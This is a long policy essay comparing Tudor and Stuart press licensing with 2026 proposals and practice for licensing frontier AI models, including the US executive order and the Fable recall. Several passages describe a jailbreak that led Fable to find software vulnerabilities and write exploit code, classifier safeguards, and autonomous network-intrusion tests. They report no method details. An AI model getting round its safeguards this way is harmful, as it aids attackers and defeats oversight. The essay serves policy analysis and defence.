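# Would licensing frontier AI models repeat the failures of early modern press licensing?

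## Press licensing in England and proposals to license AI

Press licensing was a system of government control that made it illegal to print a book in England without permission. It began in the 1530s under Henry VIII and ended in 1695. From 1557, the Stationers' Company, a London guild of printers, booksellers and binders, also controlled nearly all of the trade. AI licensing is a much more recent proposal to require companies to get a government's permission before releasing, and perhaps before building, the most capable AI models. Critics say this would bring back the old system's censorship, monopoly and weak enforcement. Supporters answer that some models are dangerous enough for a government to stop them before release. Both sides can now cite real events, because the United States has in practice controlled some model releases since June 2026.

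In both press and AI licensing, a licence is permission that someone must obtain before acting. Lawyers use the term "prior restraint" when the law blocks a publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls a licence "an act of exclusion" and gives the example of a 1552 law in which Parliament required alehouse keepers to get licences in order to curb disorder. Pilots, banks and drug makers need licences too. Much of the dispute over AI licensing is about whether it is more like these kinds of licensing or like Tudor and Stuart censorship of the press.

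### Press controls from 1538 to 1695

In June 1530 Henry VIII ordered printers to get a bishop's approval for English books on scripture. His proclamation of 16 November 1538 extended control to all books in English. Before printing, scripture had to be shown to the King, a member of his Privy Council or a bishop, and any other book to the Council. England had just broken with Rome, and Henry wanted to keep heresy and dissent out of print. He had little concern for who owned the right to sell a book. In *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538*, the legal scholar Deazley (2008) treats this separation between control of content and ownership of titles as a crucial difference from what came later.

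The charter that Queen Mary granted to the Stationers' Company in 1557 introduced ownership. Historians still dispute the purpose of this bargain. It limited printing for sale in England to the Company's members and holders of a royal patent, which was a Crown grant to print a title or a whole class of books. Two years later, in item 51 of her Injunctions for the Church, Elizabeth I gave the High Commission, an ecclesiastical body, the job of approving books before printing.

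The guild and the censors had little formal connection until 1566, when a decree of Star Chamber, a royal court of privy councillors and senior judges, joined them. A second decree in 1586 bound them much more tightly. It required everyone with a press to register it with the Company's officers, and it barred anyone from setting up a press outside London, Oxford and Cambridge. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London were to see works before they were printed. The court also backed the guild's internal rules. Deazley (2008) explains in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* that a printer who broke a Company ordinance could now have to answer to the state.

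Star Chamber issued its most elaborate decree on 11 July 1637, and Rushworth reproduced the text in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*. The decree divided books among licensers, the officials who approved or refused a text before printing. The chief judges licensed law books, the secretaries of state licensed books on history and state affairs, the Earl Marshal licensed heraldry, and the two prelates licensed nearly everything else. The universities approved what their own presses printed. On paper, this was the high point of the licensing system, and it lasted four years. The decree lapsed in July 1641, when the Long Parliament, at odds with Charles I, abolished the courts that enforced it, Star Chamber and the High Commission.

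Parliament then restored licensing by ordinance in 1643, during the civil war. When the monarchy returned in 1660, the ordinance was void because no king had assented to it, so Charles II had to ask Parliament for a new law. His secretary of state told the Commons that "the exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped to bring on the rebellion, and nine days later the Licensing Act 1662 became law. The Act kept the substance of the 1637 decree but had milder penalties and rested on Parliament's authority instead of the royal court's. Unlike the decree, it was set to expire after two years.

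Parliament renewed the Licensing Act of 1662 in 1664 and 1665. After it lapsed in 1679, Charles tried to enforce the licensing of newsbooks by proclamation. Parliament revived the Act in 1685 and let it expire in May 1695. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley 2008) attributes its expiry more to the Stationers' control of the trade than to support for free speech.

### What a licence for a frontier model would be

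*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave an early and full statement of the idea. Its 24 authors came from universities and policy institutes as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defined a "frontier AI model" as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities included enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting cyberattacks with catastrophic results, and evading human control by deception.

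The definition covers models that "could" be dangerous because nobody can reliably predict which ones will be, and the paper wanted rules to apply before anyone knew. It left out narrow systems, such as a model that only searches for toxic compounds, because more targeted law suits them better. It also conceded that its definition was too loose to put in a statute, and suggested starting with models whose training uses some very large amount of computing power. People now commonly use "frontier model" for any general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached.

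Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a frontier model from a licence to develop one. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a new frontier model widely. It would get the licence by showing that the model met a set of safety standards, and would keep it only while the model continued to meet them. Anderljung and colleagues compared this with medicines, which a company can sell only after proper testing.

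A development licence would be required earlier, before a model is trained. The paper gives several reasons for requiring one. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers often use a new model internally or try it on a small group, so it is unclear when deployment begins. A company may also never release a model, but sell what it produces. To get the licence, a developer might have to show that its security could stop theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before starting a training run. American law already has similar arrangements. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and people who work with certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection.

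English press law offers a close parallel to the deployment licence but, it seems, not to the development licence. Authors could commit treason by what they wrote, but they needed a licence only when the text went to the printer. Requiring permission to train a model is somewhat like requiring permission to start a manuscript, which makes the development licence seem the more intrusive of the two. Its defenders can reply that a trained model, unlike an unpublished manuscript, can have effects long before release, because a company may use it internally or a thief may steal it.

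The 2023 proposal was also cautious about licensing. It would have reserved licences for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate, and it said that requiring them for 2023 models might be excessive. It presented licensing alongside milder tools, including voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that could fine a company after a breach. It also warned that a regulator short of expertise is vulnerable to regulatory capture, where regulated firms steer the rules to their own advantage, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise.

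### Three permissions behind one word

Printers in early modern England used "licence" for permissions that came from different people and did different things. People arguing about AI licensing can go wrong by treating these permissions as the same.

Under one form of press licensing, a licenser read each book and approved or refused it based on its contents. The AI counterpart is government approval of a particular model, as under a deployment licence. The examination differs because a model has no fixed text to read. An examiner instead has to run dangerous-capability tests to try to find out whether the model can give substantial help with serious harm, such as a major cyberattack. But the legal structure is the same, because in both cases an official examines a finished product and decides whether it may be released.

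Another kind of licence was the guild's permission to print a title. A member of the Stationers' Company obtained it from the Company's officers and had it entered in their Register, after which no other member could print that title. This permission did not necessarily depend on the book's content. In December 1557 the Company fined Robert Caley four shillings for printing a book without its officers' licence. John King had the Company's licence for *A Sacke Full of Newes*, but Mary's Privy Council condemned the work as a "lewd play" soon afterwards. Both cases appear in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008). Entry in the Register became compulsory for every book only in 1637, and printers then needed it in addition to official approval (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637*).

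The closest equivalent in AI is a licence for a company. Anderljung and colleagues note in a footnote that a government could license "either the activity or the entity", meaning either the release of a given model or the firm that makes models. The match is only partial. Membership of the Stationers' Company resembled an entity licence because it decided who could be in the business, but register entry also gave one member a perpetual property right against the others. The 2023 proposal includes no such right, so two licensed companies could build models with identical abilities and neither would have a claim against the other.

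Running a press required a separate permission, which covered the equipment. In 1637 the court named twenty master printers and allowed no others except the King's and the universities' printers. Each of the twenty had to put up a £300 bond against printing anything unlicensed, and most could keep no more than two presses. Joiners who built presses, smiths who forged their ironwork and founders who cast type also had to tell the Company who the customer was before starting work.

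Governments could regulate AI through computing power, much as England regulated printing through presses. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, which a government can look for without judging what the model will be like. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, called for a licensing regime covering, among other things, "the amount of compute" that developers use. A rule requiring chip sellers to report their largest customers would resemble the 1637 rule that required joiners to report whom they were building presses for. But the Stuart rules applied to anyone who owned even a single press, while a threshold set at "very large" amounts of computing power would exempt most people who train models.

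Henry VIII's order of 1538 required texts to be approved but left the printing trade unchanged. The decree of 1637 required each book to be approved, entered in the Stationers' Register and printed on an authorised press. England therefore had several licensing systems, some much stricter than others, and anyone comparing them with AI licensing has to specify which one they mean.

### What writers have drawn from the press

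Cinar (2025), in *Understanding technology regulation through history*, follows English law on printing from the 1470s to the copyright statute of 1710 and finds a recurring pattern. The authorities welcomed the press until it threatened them. Interest groups, chiefly the state and the Stationers, then shaped the rules through their dealings with one another. Once those groups had allied, only an upheaval from outside could correct the arrangement. Economic power largely decided whose interests the law served. Cinar concludes that a group needed both money and a direct stake in the technology to influence regulation, and that preventing monopoly and censorship required a wide range of groups to take part.

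Cinar, a doctoral candidate at McGill, says in the university's announcement *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025) that technology giants influence AI rules today much as rich printers influenced press rules. He says the remedy is to bring in "a broad range of stakeholders".

The two lessons are in tension. If money and a stake in the technology bring influence, inviting people who have neither may change little. Dissenters within the English trade could lose badly. In November 1660, a group of printers unhappy with the booksellers who ran the Stationers' Company petitioned the King for a company of their own and failed. Cinar's warning about alliances seems more useful for AI, because it draws attention to what the regulator and the largest firms get from each other. Cinar offers the press only as a "heuristic lens", proposes no specific rules, and grants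 that the scale and speed of AI have no direct historical parallel.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses the same history to argue against rules written specifically for AI. Press licensing is his first example in a long line of overreactions to new things, including novels, elevators and, in the 1950s, comic books. "We marvel, then we fear, then we regulate," he writes. In his account, the Crown presented a threat to its own power as a threat to public order and created a special regime to control the press. For AI he would rely on existing law that applies to everybody, through compensation for harm, contract, consumer protection and criminal penalties. He argues that rules written for one technology rest on guesses about its future, become outdated, and come under the influence of the biggest companies.

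His case against hasty rules is strong where courts can remedy the harm afterwards, as they can for most of the AI problems he discusses, such as defamation by chatbots and deceptive deepfakes. But he also explains that the Crown turned to licensing because punishment came too late. By the time officials had caught a printer, countless copies were already in circulation. It may well be good that seditious pamphlets could spread this way, but it is harder to say the same of a model that can help make a biological weapon. The problem is greatest with open-weight models, because anyone can download and keep their trained parameters.

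Other writers draw different lessons from the printing press. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) recounts that Pope Leo X, unable to control presses that had already spread across Europe, forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval in 1515. The commentary calls this "ham-handed" but treats it as an early example of a sound principle, that a government should oversee a technology's effects when it cannot control the technology. Dickinson considers the Church's approval rule an overreaction. In *The AI Attenuation Problem*, Newman (2025) uses the history of the English press to ask whether American free-speech law protects a message, or an editorial decision, when an AI system produces it with no human choosing the words.

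### How to tell whether a failure would repeat

The same papal rule can serve as both a model and a warning, so resemblance alone does not decide much. It is more informative to find what caused each alleged failure of press licensing and ask whether a given AI licensing scheme would share that cause.

The historian David Loades, whom Deazley quotes, judged that under Henry VIII "enforcement fell far short of intention" and that illicit books kept appearing. This was partly because the Privy Council, which was responsible for most of the licensing, was badly overworked and acted against printers only occasionally. An AI licensing agency could easily be overloaded too if it had too few people who understand the models, though more money and hiring can help with that. Secret presses also weakened enforcement, and a bigger budget for reading manuscripts would not have helped find them.

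England required approval before printing in 1538, nineteen years before the Stationers got their charter, so the requirement did not by itself give the guild its monopoly. The charter, the royal patents and the decrees that enforced them are more likely causes. An AI licence that carried no exclusive rights would lack those causes, but it could still produce a similar result if only the richest companies could afford the tests. Each failure of press licensing therefore also needs to be checked for new causes that did not exist under the Stuarts.

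How much licensing censors depends largely on the standard the examiner applies. A licenser in 1637 had to certify that a book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England or the government, "nor contrary to good Life, or good Manners". Almost any opinion could fail that standard. A test of whether an AI model helps people build weapons is much narrower, as long as its scope does not expand.

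This method is limited because English press licensing is a single case in which several causes acted together, and historians disagree about some of them. It still requires supporters of AI licensing to show that the cause of the earlier failure is absent from the proposed scheme. Critics who accept that it is absent but still expect the same failure must argue from evidence about AI, not from the history of the Stationers' Company.

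## How permission to release an AI model is granted

Any approval system has to settle what triggers a review, who carries it out, what the applicant must submit, how long the reviewer may take, what the reviewer can decide, and whether anyone can appeal. The Star Chamber decree of 1637 clearly stated what needed review and who would review it. The United States has been settling these questions for AI models since the spring of 2026, partly in a published order and partly case by case, and the order is a poor guide to what happened in the cases.

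### Executive Order 14409

The order grew out of one model, Mythos, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the whole sequence of government action back to that announcement.

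At the time, the government tested models by agreement with their makers. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had made new agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), allowing it to evaluate models before public release. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar agreements from 2024, which the department had renegotiated.

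Some officials wanted more and publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves American medicines. President Trump abandoned a draft order in May and signed a revised one on 2 June. The draft had asked companies for 90 days' access to a model before wider release, according to Tom's Hardware, and the final version asked for up to 30. Both versions stated that they did not create a licensing requirement.

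The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* uses classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" to determine whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the main US intelligence agencies, decides whether a model crosses the threshold. Only cyber abilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition, even though such weapons were among the main worries behind the 2023 licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues.

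The developer can start the process by asking the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. This access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The public gets the model later, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage may last.

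The order does not provide for a decision to approve or refuse a release. The process ends once the NSA director has decided whether a model is covered and the government has helped choose the early partners. Nobody can appeal, and under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, nobody has a right to enforce the order against the government in court.

CAISI had been doing this kind of testing but got no role, and the Commerce Department declined to answer Axios's questions about this. Within days, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

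Section 3(c), the clause that matters most to the dispute over licensing, provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing rule. It does not take away powers they hold under other laws, and section 5(a) expressly preserves those powers. The Commerce Department used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order. Tech Policy Press reads section 3(c) as explicitly forbidding an FDA-style system, which seems a little too strong.

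### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners working on cyberdefence. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers before the launch to attack those safeguards, for a total of thousands of hours.

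At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, from using its Fable and Mythos models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown that night, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that a US official had confirmed the directive. According to the Center for AI Safety, the US government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

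The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, but Anthropic understood that it was about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same thing on other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code.

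If that is right, the report showed very little about what was special or especially dangerous in Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. It also wrote that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, so CAISI seems to have done some of the examining even though the June order left it out.

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable became available to users worldwide again on 1 July. Even after the legal restriction on Mythos had ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on extending the model to its other Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

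As for the terms, Anthropic's post records one technical change and four commitments. The change was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Fable passes whatever it blocks to an older model, Opus 4.8. The commitments were:

- earlier government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, for testing before broad release
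- fast warnings to the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and did not call any of them a condition of restoring access to its models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). His account sounds more like a negotiation. Anthropic's account does not mention any test that Fable failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June. While the models were still unavailable, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the country had no clear answer about who should make such a decision or what evidence should trigger it.

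Strictly speaking, this was a recall, since Fable was already on sale. A fairly close parallel from the English press is John King's *A Sacke Full of Newes*, which the Privy Council condemned even though the Stationers had licensed it. Anthropic had no licence, but it had tested Fable with the government, and this did not prevent the recall.

Anthropic objected that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop frontier companies from releasing anything, because users can get around every current safeguard to some extent. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding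 would presumably score low on the first criterion, given what weaker models could do. Officials could use such a scale to justify their decisions, and companies could use it to challenge them. But it does not bind the government, and the companies drafting it would be grading jailbreaks of their own products.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said, in a passage quoted by the Center for American Progress, that the government had asked for the limited preview and knew who the partners were. Sobhan (2026) also reported the request in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green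 light" for a broad release.

Twelve days passed between the preview and the reported clearance, well inside the order's 30 days. The sequence looks much like the one in the order. OpenAI showed the government its plans and what the model could do, then gave the model to known partners while the public waited. The clearance at the end is new, because the order as written has no approval step.

By mid-July the government was reportedly choosing early users as well. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for their partner lists. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

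### The unpublished August framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework through which companies would submit models. Shortly before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the framework would really be voluntary were all still in doubt. On 3 August an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

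The next day the administration told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) added that officials still planned a public event to promote the framework. It also reported that companies that had not been briefed might decline to volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to.

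Three people familiar with the policy said it would cover the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Open-weight models were less capable, which is a reason to worry about them less, but nobody can recall them the way the Commerce Department recalled Fable. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

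In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for publication of the White House framework for testing AI models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

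The AI commitments that the White House announced in December belong to a separate accord, which six companies signed at the end of September. Duball described the accord in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a form of self-regulation built on independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the signatories agreed that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The pledges cover how companies monitor their own models and do not settle whether a company may release one.

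### Voluntary review or licensing in fact

Adam Conner, who wrote both the October Lawfare article and the Center for American Progress piece, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". The Center is a think tank close to the Democrats, but Conner reports that experts across the political spectrum describe it the same way. In his account, the president has taken control of what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them, without a statute and mostly in secret.

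The administration says companies take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for Congress, similarly describes the order as expanding "voluntary national security oversight" without introducing licensing. On this view, companies are agreeing to a government request, and officials have not approved any private company's release.

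The two sides disagree partly because the Congressional Research Service is describing the text of the order, which it gets right, and Conner is mostly describing what officials did afterwards. Seeing what happened to a company that refused would help decide between them, and OpenAI did not refuse. But it had just watched Anthropic lose its two newest models in an evening, and Altman's message makes it fairly clear that OpenAI would not have limited the launch on its own. Whatever the order says, "licensing" seems a fair word when a company wants to release a product, holds it back at the government's request and releases it after officials agree.

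Conner also claims that the administration is punishing companies for refusing its requests, but the evidence for this is weaker. Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before the launch, and the directive followed a report about a jailbreak. Conner points to the administration's separate fight with Anthropic, which the Department of Defense has been trying to label a "supply chain risk". That fight is a good reason to want the June decision explained, but it does not show why the Commerce Department acted, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The best-documented cases also involve only two companies in a few weeks of one summer, which is little evidence for a whole system.

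England also had a period of licensing without a statute, when Charles II relied on a proclamation to control newsbooks. The American practice is in one respect harder to follow than the Stuart one, because a small AI company in the autumn of 2026 could not look up whether the August framework covered its model. A printer in 1637 could read in the decree which official had to approve a law book and what that official had to certify.

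### Proposals for a gate in law

Several critics of the 2026 practice, including Anthropic, want Congress to give the government more formal power over releases. Two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should legally be able to block dangerous deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for transparency, mandatory testing and audits, and government power to block or reverse a deployment if outside assessors find unacceptable risks. Anthropic complied with the directive but complained that the process was not "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

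The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The administration would have to disclose each use of the power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. The Center would apply these protections to any restriction, whatever law the government relied on, and to open-weight models too. It cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this approach.

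Both proposals look more like a veto than a licence. A deployment licence requires a company to wait for the regulator's approval, whereas a veto lets it release a model unless the government objects. The difference matters most when the reviewer is slow or short of staff, because a licence then holds back safe models along with dangerous ones, and a veto allows both to be released. Under press licensing, the burden of delay fell on authors and printers. People who think a single bad release could be catastrophic will want it to fall on AI developers too, while those who expect most reviews to find nothing will prefer a veto.

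Third Way, a centrist think tank, has proposed mandatory vetting in place of the voluntary vetting in the June order. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, including code, training data and the trained model. Those that failed to comply could not lawfully deploy the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

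The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would strictly require developers to take part in an examination, but a developer that cooperated fully would meet the bill's condition for release even if the results were alarming. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and that system might include a real licence. The bill would therefore make mandatory the examination that is voluntary under the June order. It would leave for later the decision about whether an examined model may be released, which officials seem to have been making informally since June.

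The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to the magazine Reason in November 2026, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The developer of a banned system could not apply for permission, so most of the procedural questions would not arise. The ban's reach would depend almost entirely on how the statute defined a precursor, and legislators would have to settle in advance questions that a licensing agency could have considered one model at a time.

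### Triggers based on the model or the company

All of these schemes need a rule about whom they cover. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the June order both use features of the model to decide this. The bill's rule is based on the number of computing operations used in training, and the order's relies on tests of what the model can do.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the rules should instead apply to a company once its AI development reaches a certain scale, measured for example by yearly spending on AI research and development. One reason they gave is that training computation is an unreliable guide to danger and becomes less reliable as methods change. For example, a developer can now make a model much more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which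 a count of training operations doesn't capture. Another reason is that many of the risks come from a company's conduct, such as how well it guards against theft and how it uses models internally before release. Rules about companies can address that conduct directly, and they spare a small firm or university group that happens to cross a technical threshold once.

The weakness of a spending threshold is that a model can be dangerous without being expensive to build. If a small company finds a cheap way to build a model that is very good at hacking, the threshold will miss it, though a test of the model would catch it if somebody ran one.

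The events of June give some support to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Fable and Mythos shared one underlying model, so a test of raw capability would have given the same result for both. Anthropic released one to the public and the other only to a few partners because their safeguards differed, and the government was apparently worried that someone had got round a safeguard. Companies maintain safeguards separately from the model, and Anthropic built a new one in under three weeks without having to train a new Fable. Approval of a model on a particular day can therefore be a poor guide to the product people will be using a month later.

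Another problem with testing models is that the NSA must test a model to find out whether it is covered, but the June order lets the developer decide whether to submit it. A trigger based on the company would establish who has to submit models. During the Fable dispute, Axios quoted a similar suggestion that the government assess each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. This would separate the review from the launch date and could catch models that a company uses internally and never sells.

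A trigger based on company size is not enough, because any decision to stop a release must still be about a particular model. It seems sensible to use a company's size to decide whether it must submit models for testing, and the test results to decide which models the government may hold back. The 1637 decree also covered both printers and individual works, but it barred printers who were not on its list from running a press, whereas an AI company below the spending threshold would have fewer duties than its larger rivals.

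## The case for stopping a dangerous model before release

The officials who held back models in the summer of 2026 explained very little of their reasoning, so the best statements of the safety case come from outside government. In *Check Before Launch*, written for Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before the public can use them, and that it should do the same for its most powerful AI models and keep any that fail off the market.

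The comparison with medicines is only as good as the argument underneath it, which has five premises:

- Some models can enable very large harm.
- Releasing such a model may be irreversible.
- Punishing people afterwards would neither deter the harm nor repair it.
- Tests can detect the danger in time.
- A gate, meaning a power to hold a model back before release, costs less than the harm it prevents.

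The argument needs all five to be at least roughly true. The evidence from 2026 supports some much better than others, and it is considerably stronger for hacking than for biological weapons.

### How much harm a model could enable

Britain's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the government's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, without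 human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027.

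The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because both models did original security research of a kind it had not seen before. The security firm Irregular had tested the older model separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two tests differ, so these results don't necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that a model can now do the work of a skilled intruder against a fairly well-protected company, which is alarming but still some way from a national catastrophe.

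OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for the worst cases. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that early results were too strong to rule out a Critical rating.

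For biological weapons, companies have also mostly reported what they cannot rule out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, records that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. That is a reason for caution, but a weaker finding than a successful break-in. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy summarises the review as finding that models can write laboratory instructions and troubleshoot experiments, but that the effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain because making a weapon also involves practical barriers.

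The review covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates Fable, Mythos and Astra. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed biological misuse among seven areas in which the company had disrupted malicious activity between December 2025 and August 2026. People are evidently trying to misuse these models, but an attempt that a company stopped doesn't show how much the model could have helped.

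So the premise looks well established for serious harm by hacking. It is plausible for harm on the scale of a pandemic, but much less well established. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, also describes the catastrophic effects as "still theoretical".

### Whether a release can be undone

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as the Fable shutdown showed, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily and can run it unmonitored.

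A model may cause permanent harm even if the company can withdraw it. Withdrawing the model would not stop an infection that had begun to spread or return stolen files. Preventing such harm after release depends on someone noticing the misuse before the damage is done. Hacking sometimes leaves a trail of suspicious requests, and Anthropic's disruptions show that a company can act on one, but an attacker seeking a biological weapon might need only a few useful answers.

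The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would work more like an emergency brake than a pre-release review. Private auditors would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they judged a model to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict it, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. For a closely monitored model on a company's own servers, the emergency power might achieve much of what a review would, with less burden. Open-weight models would have to be stopped before release, so for them the power would have to work as a pre-release review.

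### Whether punishment afterwards is enough

Punishment could deter either the attacker or the developer. Attackers who work for a hostile state are mostly out of reach of the courts, and someone willing to start an epidemic may not care about prison. Developers are easier to find and have more to lose, which is why Dickinson would rely on compensation and ordinary criminal law.

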